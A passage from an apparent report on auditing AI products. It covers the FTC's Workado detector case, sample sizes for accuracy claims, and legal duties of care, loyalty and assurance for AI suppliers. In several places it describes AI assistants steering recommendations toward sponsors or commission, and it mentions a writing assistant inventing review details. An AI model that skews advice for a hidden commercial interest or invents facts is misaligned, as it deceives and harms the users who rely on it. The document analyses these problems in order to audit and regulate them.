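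None of the chatbot experiments above measured steering in a product that real companies were paying to influence. The audit of live recommendations in September 2026 recorded what ChatGPT and Google's products told shoppers, but it had no version without commercial interests for comparison. Outsiders can sometimes get a comparison by waiting for a commercial relationship to change. If a hotel stops paying commission on 1 March, an auditor can ask the booking assistant the same questions in February and March, and track similar hotels whose commission stays the same. If the first hotel's share of recommendations falls from 40 to 25 percent while the other hotels' share falls by 2 points, the difference-in-differences is 13 points. The auditor needs to know when the commission ended, which the hotel can reveal even if the booking site won't.

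## Testing claims that a product is fit for its purpose

An AI product can treat all its customers alike, earn no commission from anyone, and still be unfit for its purpose. A recruitment assistant that picked candidates at random would usually pass the four-fifths rule, but it would be useless to an employer. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that ethics guidelines and policy proposals often assume a product works, and then ask whether its use is fair or whether someone might misuse it. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, mostly compare selection rates and rarely mention whether the tool has been validated. The paper argues that functionality should come first, since a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

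"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. Some products attempted an impossible task, some had engineering faults, some failed only after release, and some had sellers who exaggerated the product's abilities. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. The cases came from a collection of reported incidents, so they illustrate the ways AI products fail but can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

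AI has become far more capable since 2022, so the paper's claim that fears of AI working too well are premature is much less convincing now. But a supplier can still sell a capable model for a job that nobody has tested it on.

### What the law requires of sellers

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a business that sells goods to consumers automatically guarantees that they are fit for the purposes people commonly buy such goods for. The goods must also be fit for any purpose the supplier said they would serve or the consumer made known, unless the consumer didn't rely on the supplier's judgement or it was unreasonable to rely on it. The law counts software as goods, but a subscription to an online assistant may be a service, which must be reasonably fit for a purpose the consumer has made known.

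American sales law has similar rules. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a merchant gives an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. If a seller has reason to know that the buyer wants the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller to choose them, the seller also gives an implied warranty that they suit that purpose. A specific statement such as "98 percent accurate" can create an express warranty. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as goods, so these rules help buyers of AI products less than buyers of physical goods.

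In a warranty claim, the buyer generally has to prove that the product fell short. Under advertising law, however, the FTC requires a business to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. How much evidence, or substantiation, the business needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the cost of testing. A seller who makes a claim without enough evidence can therefore break the rule even if later tests show that the claim was true.

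DoNotPay, for example, sold an online legal service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the level of a human lawyer (Marketing Brew, 2024). To make that case, the agency did not need to run the comparison itself.

### The Workado case

Workado's AI detector used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and published for anyone to use, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. The students trained the model to distinguish research abstracts written by people from abstracts written by ChatGPT.

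Workado advertised the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It said the detector had learned from blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. From September 2023 to August 2024 it offered unlimited use for $49 a month. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested the detector under these conditions and had taken its accuracy figure from the students' published results. Those results included other figures:

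| Text in the students' tests | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 74.5% at best |
| Non-academic, by AI | Share correctly identified as AI-written | 53.2% |

The 98.3 percent figure came from a real test, but the test used a different kind of text from what Workado's customers were likely to submit.

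The FTC's announcement gives 53 percent as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and compares the product to a coin toss. The complaint shows that 53 percent is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it catches, and that its overall accuracy on non-academic text was as high as 74.5 percent. Sensitivity is the figure a marketer needs to judge whether a detector will flag AI-written copy, while a student who fears a false accusation of cheating needs the specificity, the share of human-written texts that the detector correctly clears.

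The complaint doesn't give the detector's specificity, the share of human texts it correctly identifies as human. If both non-academic results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the specificity was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8 percent. If an editor used such a detector on 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, it would correctly flag about 53 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 900, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be mistakes. Its accuracy would still be 91.5 percent, because most of the articles are human-written and it correctly identifies most of those. A program that labeled every article human would score 90 percent. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the seller also discloses what share of the test texts came from AI.

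Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. The company must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance after one year, then annually for the next three years.

In the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the rule on evidence covers detectors for images and video as well as text, and the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must post a description of the supporting evidence on a product's web pages within a day of making a claim about that product. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The FTC's list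 of terms includes no refunds or fine for the original claims, and it doesn't specify how many texts, or what kinds, would make the evidence sufficient.

### Turning a claim into a test

Before testing a claim, an auditor has to specify the task, the users, the conditions, the measure and the threshold. For a detector like Workado's, these might be:

| | What the advertising said | What an auditor could test |
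|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell AI writing from human writing | Classify a complete English text of 300 to 800 words |
| Users | Marketers, students and other writers | Marketers and students, with separate results for each |
| Conditions | Text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | Equal numbers of texts from each model, some edited by people |
| Measure | "Accuracy" | Sensitivity and specificity |
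| Threshold | 98% | At least 98% on both |

Some of these choices will be open to dispute. Workado's product highlighted each sentence in red, orange or green, according to how likely it was to be AI-written, but gave no overall verdict. A text with three red sentences and ten green ones could count as either human or AI, so before seeing any results, the auditor needs a rule for converting colours into a verdict. The rule should match how customers would reasonably interpret the display.

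The test texts should resemble what customers submit. The supplier's logs are the best guide, but they may not record whether a person or an AI wrote each text, which the auditor needs to know. An auditor can instead commission texts from people who use the product, then give an AI similar instructions to generate the rest. None of the texts should have been in the product's training data.

Good results on one type of text can hide failure on another. If nine in ten test texts were academic and the detector performed as the students found, its overall accuracy would be about 96 percent, even though it misclassified a quarter of the non-academic texts. An auditor should therefore test enough texts of each type to draw a separate conclusion about each.

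A product can also meet its seller's claim and still be unfit for some uses. Raji and her co-authors point out that a seller's specifications may be too low for the problem the buyer needs to solve. A detector with 98 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves. That may be good enough for a marketer who wants to know which paragraphs to rewrite, but not for a university that punishes students based only on the detector's result.

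If the seller doesn't say how accurate the product is, the auditor has to set a minimum accuracy and justify it by the harm a mistake would do and by what customers could use instead. An auditor can accept more mistakes from a recipe assistant than from a program that checks whether two medicines are safe together.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the seller claims 98 percent accuracy and the auditor wants to detect a true accuracy of 95 percent. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and 80 percent power, the auditor needs approximately:

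n = [1.645 × √(0.98 × 0.02) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)]² / (0.98 − 0.95)² = 190 cases

The test is one-sided because nobody would object if the product were better than advertised. In 190 cases, a 98 percent accurate product makes about 4 errors on average, and a 95 percent accurate product makes 9 or 10. The auditor would reject the claim of 98 percent accuracy if the product made 8 or more errors. By exact calculation, this rule has a 74 percent chance of detecting the weaker product, not the 80 percent given by the formula, which treats the number of errors as if it could be a fraction. Reaching 80 percent takes about 226 cases.

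This sample is enough to challenge a claim, but a seller who must hold evidence for the claim has a harder task, because failing to disprove a figure of 98 percent does not show that it is true. A seller whose product makes no errors in 149 cases can be 95 percent confident that its accuracy is above 98 percent. But if the true figure is 98.3 percent, some errors are likely, and the seller would need about 12,800 cases for an 80 percent chance of showing that accuracy exceeds 98 percent. If the seller instead advertised "more than 95 percent", it would need about 200 cases for the same chance of supporting the claim.

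A test that finds no dangerous failures can only put an upper limit on how often they occur. Suppose a medical assistant gives 300 answers and none is dangerous. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. The test therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but not that it is lower still. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n when there are no failures in n cases.

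An assistant that gave a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 would pass this test 74 percent of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers without a failure. A widely used assistant may need a rate that low, because if it gave a million answers a day, a failure rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous answers each day.

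Like the earlier sample-size formula, these calculations assume independent, representative cases. They also assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If an LLM judge misses one dangerous answer in ten, 300 answers without a flag support an upper limit of about 1.1 percent on the rate of dangerous answers.

### A test of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested claims about AI products for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had connected language models to their legal databases, which should make the models less likely to hallucinate (state false information as fact). LexisNexis promised linked legal citations free of hallucinations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations.

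The researchers preregistered their study and asked each product just over 200 legal questions. Some questions contained a false premise, to test whether the product would correct it. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. LexisNexis's tool answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42 percent.

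With about 200 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around 17 percent runs from roughly 12 to 22 percent, so chance can't explain the gap between this result and a claim that the products avoid hallucinations altogether. But the researchers chose many of the questions because they expected them to be difficult, so lawyers who ask more routine questions may see fewer errors. The researchers also tested products from 2024, which ran on much weaker models than those available now.

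LexisNexis's promise shows that the result of an audit can depend on how the claim is defined. A linked citation can lead to a real case even when the answer misdescribes that case. Someone who checked only that the links worked might find no fault, even though a lawyer who read the promise as a guarantee of reliable answers would be badly misled. An auditor could show the advertisement to lawyers, ask what they think it promises, and test the product against that reading.

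### Assistants with no stated purpose

A general-purpose assistant is harder to test because its seller may not promise that it will do any particular job. Commenting on a July 2026 FTC proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that accuracy is easy to define for a program that classifies medical cases, where the right answers are known. They consider it less clear for a program that evaluates job applications and "incoherent" for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They compare a chatbot to a search engine, whose algorithm can't be called simply accurate or inaccurate.

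This is a good objection to a single accuracy score, but an auditor can test the assistant one task at a time. If the supplier's website shows the assistant preparing a tax return, the auditor can have it prepare returns for which the correct answers are known. It is less clear whether the assistant's ordinary purpose includes tasks that the supplier doesn't mention. Frequent use may make them part of that purpose, but the case is much stronger if the supplier knows about the use and encourages it.

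Some statements are too vague to test. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) quote OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" and call it an aspiration. The statement sets no standard that a product could fail to meet. A supplier that makes only such statements has little to substantiate, although the implied warranties and guarantees may still apply.

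### Disclaimers and updates

A supplier might promise expert financial help on its website but warn customers in its terms of service not to rely on the answers. In Australia, those terms can't exclude the consumer guarantees. American sellers can often disclaim implied warranties with words such as "as is", but express promises are harder to disclaim. The FTC generally treats a misleading headline as deceptive even if the fine print corrects it.

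A disclaimer that narrows a claim, however, changes what the auditor should test. If the seller of a detector says clearly that it works only on English academic text, the auditor should test it on that kind of text. To find out whether customers notice such a limit, the auditor can randomly assign people to see the advertisement with or without the disclaimer, then ask both groups what they expect from the product. If their expectations are the same, the disclaimer has probably failed. Even a warning that customers notice may not change what they do, so the auditor should also compare the two groups' choices, as in the e-book experiment.

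Sales law mostly concerns whether goods were sound when the buyer received them, but an AI supplier can replace the model after the customer has paid. Evidence about the old version doesn't necessarily apply to the new one, so the supplier should repeat its tests after each significant update and say which version its published figures apply to.

Comparing overall scores is not enough to show that an update has improved a product. Suppose the old version of an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 960. The update may have corrected 40 wrong answers and introduced 30 new errors. McNemar's statistic is then 1.16, which is far from significant, so the supplier can't say that the product has improved. Customers who depended on the 30 answers that are now wrong are worse off, and the supplier should check whether those questions have something in common.

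### Tasks with no agreed right answer

Experts can disagree about whether a contract clause is well drafted or a business plan is sensible. An auditor can still have several experts rate each answer as acceptable or not, without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote it. The audit should report how often the experts agree, because their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the product's quality.

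If a supplier claims that its assistant is as good as a professional, the auditor can give both the same questions and compare how experts rate their answers. Suppose experts accept 90 percent of lawyers' answers, and the auditor will tolerate a shortfall of less than five percentage points from the assistant. If the two are equally good, the auditor needs about 445 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the shortfall is within this limit, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. DoNotPay would have needed a test like this to support a claim that its chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer.

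For some tasks, a high score does not show that the product works. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a program that they said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. Raji and her co-authors class this task as conceptually impossible because there is no plausible connection between facial appearance and criminality. Such a program might still score well if the photographs of convicted people came from police files and the rest from social media, because it could learn to recognise the type of photograph. An auditor should therefore ask what a correct label means before measuring how often the product is right.

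### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

The FTC's August 2025 suit against Air AI was its twelfth case about exaggerated AI claims since 2024, by DLA Piper's (2025) count. According to a later law-firm article on Mondaq, the agency appears to have largely stopped bringing such cases. The FTC also took the unusual step of setting aside, on its own initiative, its order against Rytr. It had alleged that Rytr's writing assistant generated reviews with invented details.

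The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed in July 2026, addresses what AI companies design their products to do. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, and the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal.

Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies state or imply that their systems aim to give accurate and objective answers within the limits of the technology, and consumers reasonably expect this. A company that deliberately steers answers toward another objective without telling consumers may therefore be deceiving them, whether its motive is ideology, public pressure or avoiding liability under a state law such as Colorado's. Ordinary hallucinations generally don't count as deception, because the company didn't intend them. A company can reduce its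 risk by disclosing its objective prominently enough to change what consumers expect. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require conduct the agency considers deceptive.

Much of the opposition concerns how anyone would show that a company had suppressed accuracy. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories argue that there is no "unaltered" model to compare with the finished product. A newly trained model only continues text, and developers have to make many choices to turn it into a useful assistant. An auditor can partly answer this objection with the method used to test for commercial steering, which is to remove a particular instruction and check whether the model then does better on questions with known answers. As in those tests, the comparison misses any effect that comes from training, and on contested political questions there may be no agreed measure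 of accuracy.

Szóka and colleagues say that the FTC has challenged advertising for books only when it could objectively disprove the claim, and then mainly to protect health. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to act on a petition about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not assess the slogan without judging the news itself. Like Public Knowledge, Szóka and colleagues argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from deciding which answers are unbiased. They accept, however, that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. Regulators could therefore pursue the commission-driven recommendations described earlier without adopting the broader theory.

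Other critics doubt that the proposal would help consumers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, points out that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no consumer deceived by one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to correct bias as making AI less accurate. Correcting bias can also improve accuracy. For example, if Amazon corrected its shopping assistant's errors on questions that leave out the verb "to be", the assistant would become more accurate and treat speakers of African American English more equally. In other cases accuracy and equal treatment may conflict, and an audit can show whether they do by measuring accuracy for each group before and after the change.

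Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it objectives that users wouldn't expect. But he thinks other parts of the FTC's proposal depart from the agency's established approach to deception.

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia filed a joint comment through the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would have limited legal force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according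 to the law firm BCLP (2026).

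## How audits could define a supplier's duty of care

Sellers must hold evidence for the claims they advertise, but few laws tell them to look for discrimination or steering that their advertising never mentions. A legislature could close that gap by making output audits part of a supplier's duty of care. That duty is one of four that a supplier might owe, and a supplier can meet one while breaching another:

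| Duty | What the supplier must do | How the supplier of a booking assistant could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm | It never checked whether commission was skewing the advice, and a reasonable supplier would have |
| Duty of loyalty | Not put its own interest before the customer's | It let commission skew the advice, however carefully it tested |
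| Guarantee of quality | Supply a product that meets a set standard, whether or not it was careful | The assistant can't do the job it promised |
| Assurance duty | Test the product, keep the evidence, have it checked and act on it | It has no test results, even if the advice is sound |

A duty of care depends on fault. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), a bill on AI liability, would require an injured person to prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, for instance in designing the product.

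The duty of loyalty comes from relationships such as those between patients and doctors. Patients can't easily judge a doctor's work or write a contract that covers every decision, so the law makes the doctor a fiduciary, someone who must act with loyalty and care toward the person relying on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same conditions hold for many uses of AI, though they take no position on which systems the law should cover. To design or audit a fiduciary AI, they propose establishing its context, identifying the people it serves, assessing those people's interests, and then checking the system's loyalty and care. Fiduciaries charge more to make up for the opportunities they forgo, so a loyal booking assistant, for example, might have to charge a subscription instead of taking commission.

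A regulator can enforce an assurance duty before anyone is harmed, because the missing test is itself the breach.

### Why reasonable care might include testing

A duty of reasonable care gives a chatbot's supplier little guidance. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that general-purpose technology has so many uses that it is unclear which precautions are reasonable. Output audits would make the duty more specific. Discrimination and self-serving recommendations often show up only across many answers. The supplier can test for them more cheaply than anyone else because it has the logs, the instructions and the commission rates. If reasonable care means taking cheap precautions against foreseeable harm, it includes running these tests, and a court or regulator can ask to see the results.

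*Operational Agency* (2026) makes a similar argument about security. It says that if a developer did not have testers try to make a model break its rules, this would be strong evidence that the developer breached its duty of care.

In American law, a supplier does not have a complete defence just because hardly anyone in its industry runs such audits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. Suppliers also cannot easily call steering unforeseeable, now that published experiments have shown most models favouring sponsors when an operator suggests it.

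The legal basis is the weakest part of the argument. Negligence law in common-law countries mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and seldom for purely financial losses such as an overpriced hotel room. The product liability rules in India's consumer statute also exclude economic loss, and the statute doesn't cover free services, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Most customers also couldn't prove that a bias had changed the answer they received. A statutory duty enforced by a regulator would avoid both problems. Colorado enacted such a duty of care for discrimination but later repealed it.

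### Weighing the cost of an audit

American courts often assess negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, B should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

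Suppose, to use invented figures, that an audit of a booking assistant costs $200,000. There is a 5 percent chance that the assistant has an unnoticed bias that will cost a million consumers $10 each, and the audit would catch such a bias 80 percent of the time. If the supplier then fixes the bias before it does any harm, the expected saving is:

0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000,000 × $10 = $400,000

This is twice the cost of the audit, so a supplier that skips it has not taken reasonable care. The audit would not be worth its cost if the chance of such a bias were below 2.5 percent.

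The formula also limits how much testing the duty requires. If another $200,000 of testing would raise the detection rate from 80 to 95 percent, it would save only an extra 0.05 × 0.15 × $10 million, or $75,000, so the supplier could reasonably decline to spend it.

The same reasoning can determine when to retest. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every three months, and each new model has a 5 percent chance of a bias that lasts until the next replacement and costs consumers $2.5 million. The expected saving from each retest is 0.05 × 0.80 × $2.5 million, or $100,000. If rerunning the existing questions costs $50,000, the supplier should retest every new model.

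A supplier might choose not to run the audit, because the $400,000 the audit saves goes to consumers. If the product has a 5% chance of being biased, outsiders would discover the bias only one time in ten, and the supplier would then have to repay the full $10 million, its expected cost of not looking is 0.05 × 0.10 × $10 million, or $50,000. That is a quarter of the cost of the audit, and the bias might also earn the supplier commission until it is discovered.

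Nobody knows the true value of P for a new product, although audits of similar products can help estimate it. The formula is also a poor guide to discrimination, since losing $10 because of one's race is a different wrong from losing $10 to a rounding error. The formula can help decide how much testing is reasonable, but a supplier can't excuse disparate treatment by showing that the remedy would cost more than the victims lost.

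### What the duty might contain

For the booking assistant, the duty might contain the following, with figures that are only illustrations:

| Element | What the supplier would do |
|---|---|
| Stated purposes | Publish what the assistant is for and which tasks it is unsuitable for |
| Discrimination test | Send matched requests with several kinds of identity cue |
| Steering test | Send the same requests with and without the commission, and examine the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations |
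| Fitness test | Compare the prices, dates and cancellation terms it gives with the correct ones |
| Thresholds | Show that each gap is under two percentage points and that at least 98 percent of the facts are right |
| Frequency | Test before launch and at least once a year |
| Retesting | Repeat the tests after a new model, new instructions or a new commission deal |
| Records | Keep the plan, requests, answers, model versions and failed requests for five years |
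| Independent checking | Have an outside auditor repeat a sample of the tests and add unseen questions |
| Correction and redress | Fix any failure by a deadline, test again and compensate customers |

A rule against statistically significant gaps would reward small audits. If 6 percent of pairs are discordant, as with the recruitment assistant, an audit of 50 pairs will contain about three, too few for a significant result. A rule that requires an equivalence test, in which the supplier must show that any gap is below a set limit, gives the supplier a reason to collect enough data. If the assistant has no gap, the supplier needs about 1,300 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing that any gap is under two percentage points.

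A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would require similar detail from organisations that want to verify AI products. They would have to define an acceptable level of risk mitigation and specify measurable outcomes, baselines, targets and methods of measurement.

Redress is difficult because nobody can tell which customers the bias affected. If it changed one recommendation in six, and each affected customer lost $60, the supplier could pay $10 to everyone who received one. The payments would equal the total loss, but five-sixths of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

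### Consumer Reports' principles

The *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, published by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, covers much of this for the finance industry. It contains nine principles for AI products, each with criteria, indicators and evaluation procedures.

Consumer Reports' *Principle 8*, on fairness, calls for tests with invented customers who have the same finances but different protected characteristics. The tests should also check whether the product encourages some groups more than others. *Principle 5*, on reliability, covers factual accuracy and calculations such as compound interest. It also calls for monitoring before and after release and a log of every change. *Principle 3*, on transparency, calls for the company to disclose its sources of revenue and tell users which tasks the product is not suited to.

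The fairness principle uses statistical significance to identify disparate impact, so a company could pass with a small sample unless the evaluation procedure also sets a minimum sample size or a margin.

Consumer Reports' *Principle 7* goes further on steering than the duty sketched above, by making the consumer's financial interest the product's primary objective. The company must list its conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that would make the product favour a partner over an equally suitable alternative. If it learns that the product systematically benefits the company at the consumer's expense, it must fix the problem promptly, whatever the commercial value. The company shows its loyalty partly through documents about how it developed the product, and an audit of the product's outputs could check whether it behaves as those documents describe.

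Banks already check their models, but Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, a post introducing the principles, says that they check whether a model is safe for the bank. A model could pass these checks and still be designed to extract money from customers.

Consumer Reports also proposes a "duty of vigor", under which the product must actively advance the consumer's interests. An article in Open Banker gives the example of a woman shopping for a car loan. An auditor could send the assistant many such cases and count how often it tells the customer that she can dispute a fee or ask for a human to review a refusal, which inspecting the model's internals would not reveal.

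### Box-ticking and minimal compliance

Companies may treat a duty to audit as paperwork. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that two laws signed in September define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could examine a company's controls without asking its product any questions. To prevent this, the duty has to specify which outputs to test and let an outside auditor choose some of the questions.

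Good auditors are also hard to find. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of one of the two bills by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes business groups that called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that such auditing lacked common standards. California must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out covered audits.

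A different risk is that suppliers may treat a threshold as a target. If the law tolerates a shift of two percentage points, a supplier may aim for 1.9, which would change 190,000 answers in every 10 million. The law could therefore reduce the permitted margin as the number of users grows, and require suppliers to publish the measured gap as well as whether they passed. The June 2026 version of the California bill also provided for an advanced standard for products that substantially exceed the minimum, and for yearly reviews of both standards. A deliberate instruction to discriminate or steer users should not be excused because its effect falls within the permitted margin.

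### A passed audit as a shield

An earlier version of the California bill, from March 2025, would have given developers of certified AI products a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objects that immunity discourages companies from taking care and makes injured people bear losses for which they are not responsible. It also notes that the certifying organisations would have audited their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of them.

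Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom was planning a new version of the bill with a different kind of legal protection. The Assembly committee's summary of the June 2026 version lists no such defence.

A court could instead treat a passed audit as evidence that the supplier took care over what the audit tested, in the version tested. If the law allows a defence, it can be narrow. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) describes one for manufacturers of unsafe goods, who escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time of supply. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. By analogy, an AI supplier would have a defence only if no reasonable audit could have found the problem.

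### Reasons not to look

Consumer Reports acknowledges that a supplier may be worse off in court if it finds a bias and leaves it in place than if it never looked. If a lender does nothing after discovering that its model uses a stand-in for race, the test results strengthen a claim of intentional discrimination.

American lenders now have less reason to test for discrimination. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a rule that the main law against credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect in July, but lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under federal housing law and some state laws. Consumer Reports replies that a company that doesn't test can't know whether it discriminates, so it can't claim to comply in good faith. This argument is more persuasive ethically than legally, because when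 a claimant has to prove intent, that is harder to do if the company knew nothing.

Under an assurance duty, a supplier that fails to check its product for problems is in breach, and that breach is easy to prove. The legislature could also lower the penalties for suppliers that promptly report and fix the problems they find, without limiting customers' right to compensation.

### Small suppliers

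A small hotel chain can't afford a $200,000 audit, and Hand's formula would not require one. With 50,000 customers and the other figures unchanged, the expected saving is $20,000, so the chain would need only a much cheaper test.

The hotel chain's chatbot vendor could do much of the testing once for all its clients. The Australian Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot. The business is liable if the chatbot misleads its customers, but it can seek a remedy from the vendor if the fault breached the guarantee of fitness for purpose, which gives the vendor a reason to test. The vendor can't test instructions or commission deals that the chain adds later, so the chain would still have to check those.

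### When equality, loyalty and accuracy conflict

Suppose one version of a financial assistant gives wrong answers to 3 percent of men and 9 percent of women, and another gives wrong answers to 7 percent of each. If equal numbers of men and women use it, the first version is more accurate overall, with 6 percent wrong answers against 7, but the second treats the sexes equally, and an audit can't determine which version is better.

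Consumer Reports would have the company record how it weighed the two aims and look for a less discriminatory alternative, such as a third version with errors of 3 and 4 percent. Benthall and Shekman explain a related rule in fiduciary law. Trustees who serve several people need not treat them equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance the competing interests. A supplier would break that rule if it chose the first version because wrong answers to women earned it more commission. Choosing that version for its overall accuracy might not break the rule, but could still break discrimination law.

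### Whether existing law is enough

The Australian Treasury's review, published in October 2025, found that the country's consumer law is "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI. A business can break the ban on misleading conduct even if it acts honestly and reasonably, and the Treasury saw no reason to relax this rule for chatbots that hallucinate. In one example, a shop's chatbot recommends appliances from the shop's own range. The shop doesn't necessarily mislead customers by leaving out a rival's lower price, but it may if it lets them expect the chatbot to compare every shop. The Treasury suggested clarifying some definitions and found no current need for a mandatory safety standard for AI.

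These conclusions mainly concern what the law prohibits, whereas the argument for audits is that breaches go unnoticed. The Treasury accepts that a customer who loses money by following an AI assistant's unsuitable recommendation may struggle to win damages without technical information about the assistant. It still considers the burden of proof appropriate, and notes that other complex products cause the same difficulty.

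Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024), from an Australian advocacy group, is more critical. It argues that people notice when a toaster doesn't toast but can hardly judge the quality of an AI product, so they can't use their guarantees. Australia seems to need better evidence more than new prohibitions on steering and fitness for purpose. The Treasury's finding is less reassuring about discrimination, which the review largely leaves to separate laws.

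### Using unfair-practices law against discrimination

US consumer law might also cover some discrimination. Federal and state laws prohibit unfair business practices, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) examines how this prohibition would apply to lending algorithms. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a disparate-impact case, by contrast, the claimant can rebut the business's justification by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

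An output audit can provide evidence of the injury by measuring how much worse one group's advice is. Customers can hardly avoid a difference they can't see. The third condition is less favourable to victims, because a supplier could argue that an assistant's benefits to millions of users outweigh the harm to a minority. Gillis and colleagues note that disparate-impact law involves little balancing of this kind. They also find it unclear what counts as a substantial injury when an algorithm makes the decision.

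For financial products, federal law also prohibits "abusive" practices. These include taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests, which is close to a breach of a duty of loyalty.

The FTC first used the unfairness theory against discrimination in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination law. The CFPB added a similar theory to its manual for examiners, but a federal court struck down the addition in 2023, and the CFPB dropped its appeal in 2025.

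Now that the FTC has given up disparate-impact cases, the states are more likely to develop the theory. Consumers in all 50 states can sue under laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but seven states exempt most lenders from these laws and 21 exempt insurers.

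## What legal duties to audit have achieved

For decades, American lenders have tested their models for discrimination, so lending provides the longest record of what a legal duty can achieve. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Colorado passed a law imposing a duty of care to prevent discrimination by AI, then repealed that duty before it took effect.

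### How lenders test their models

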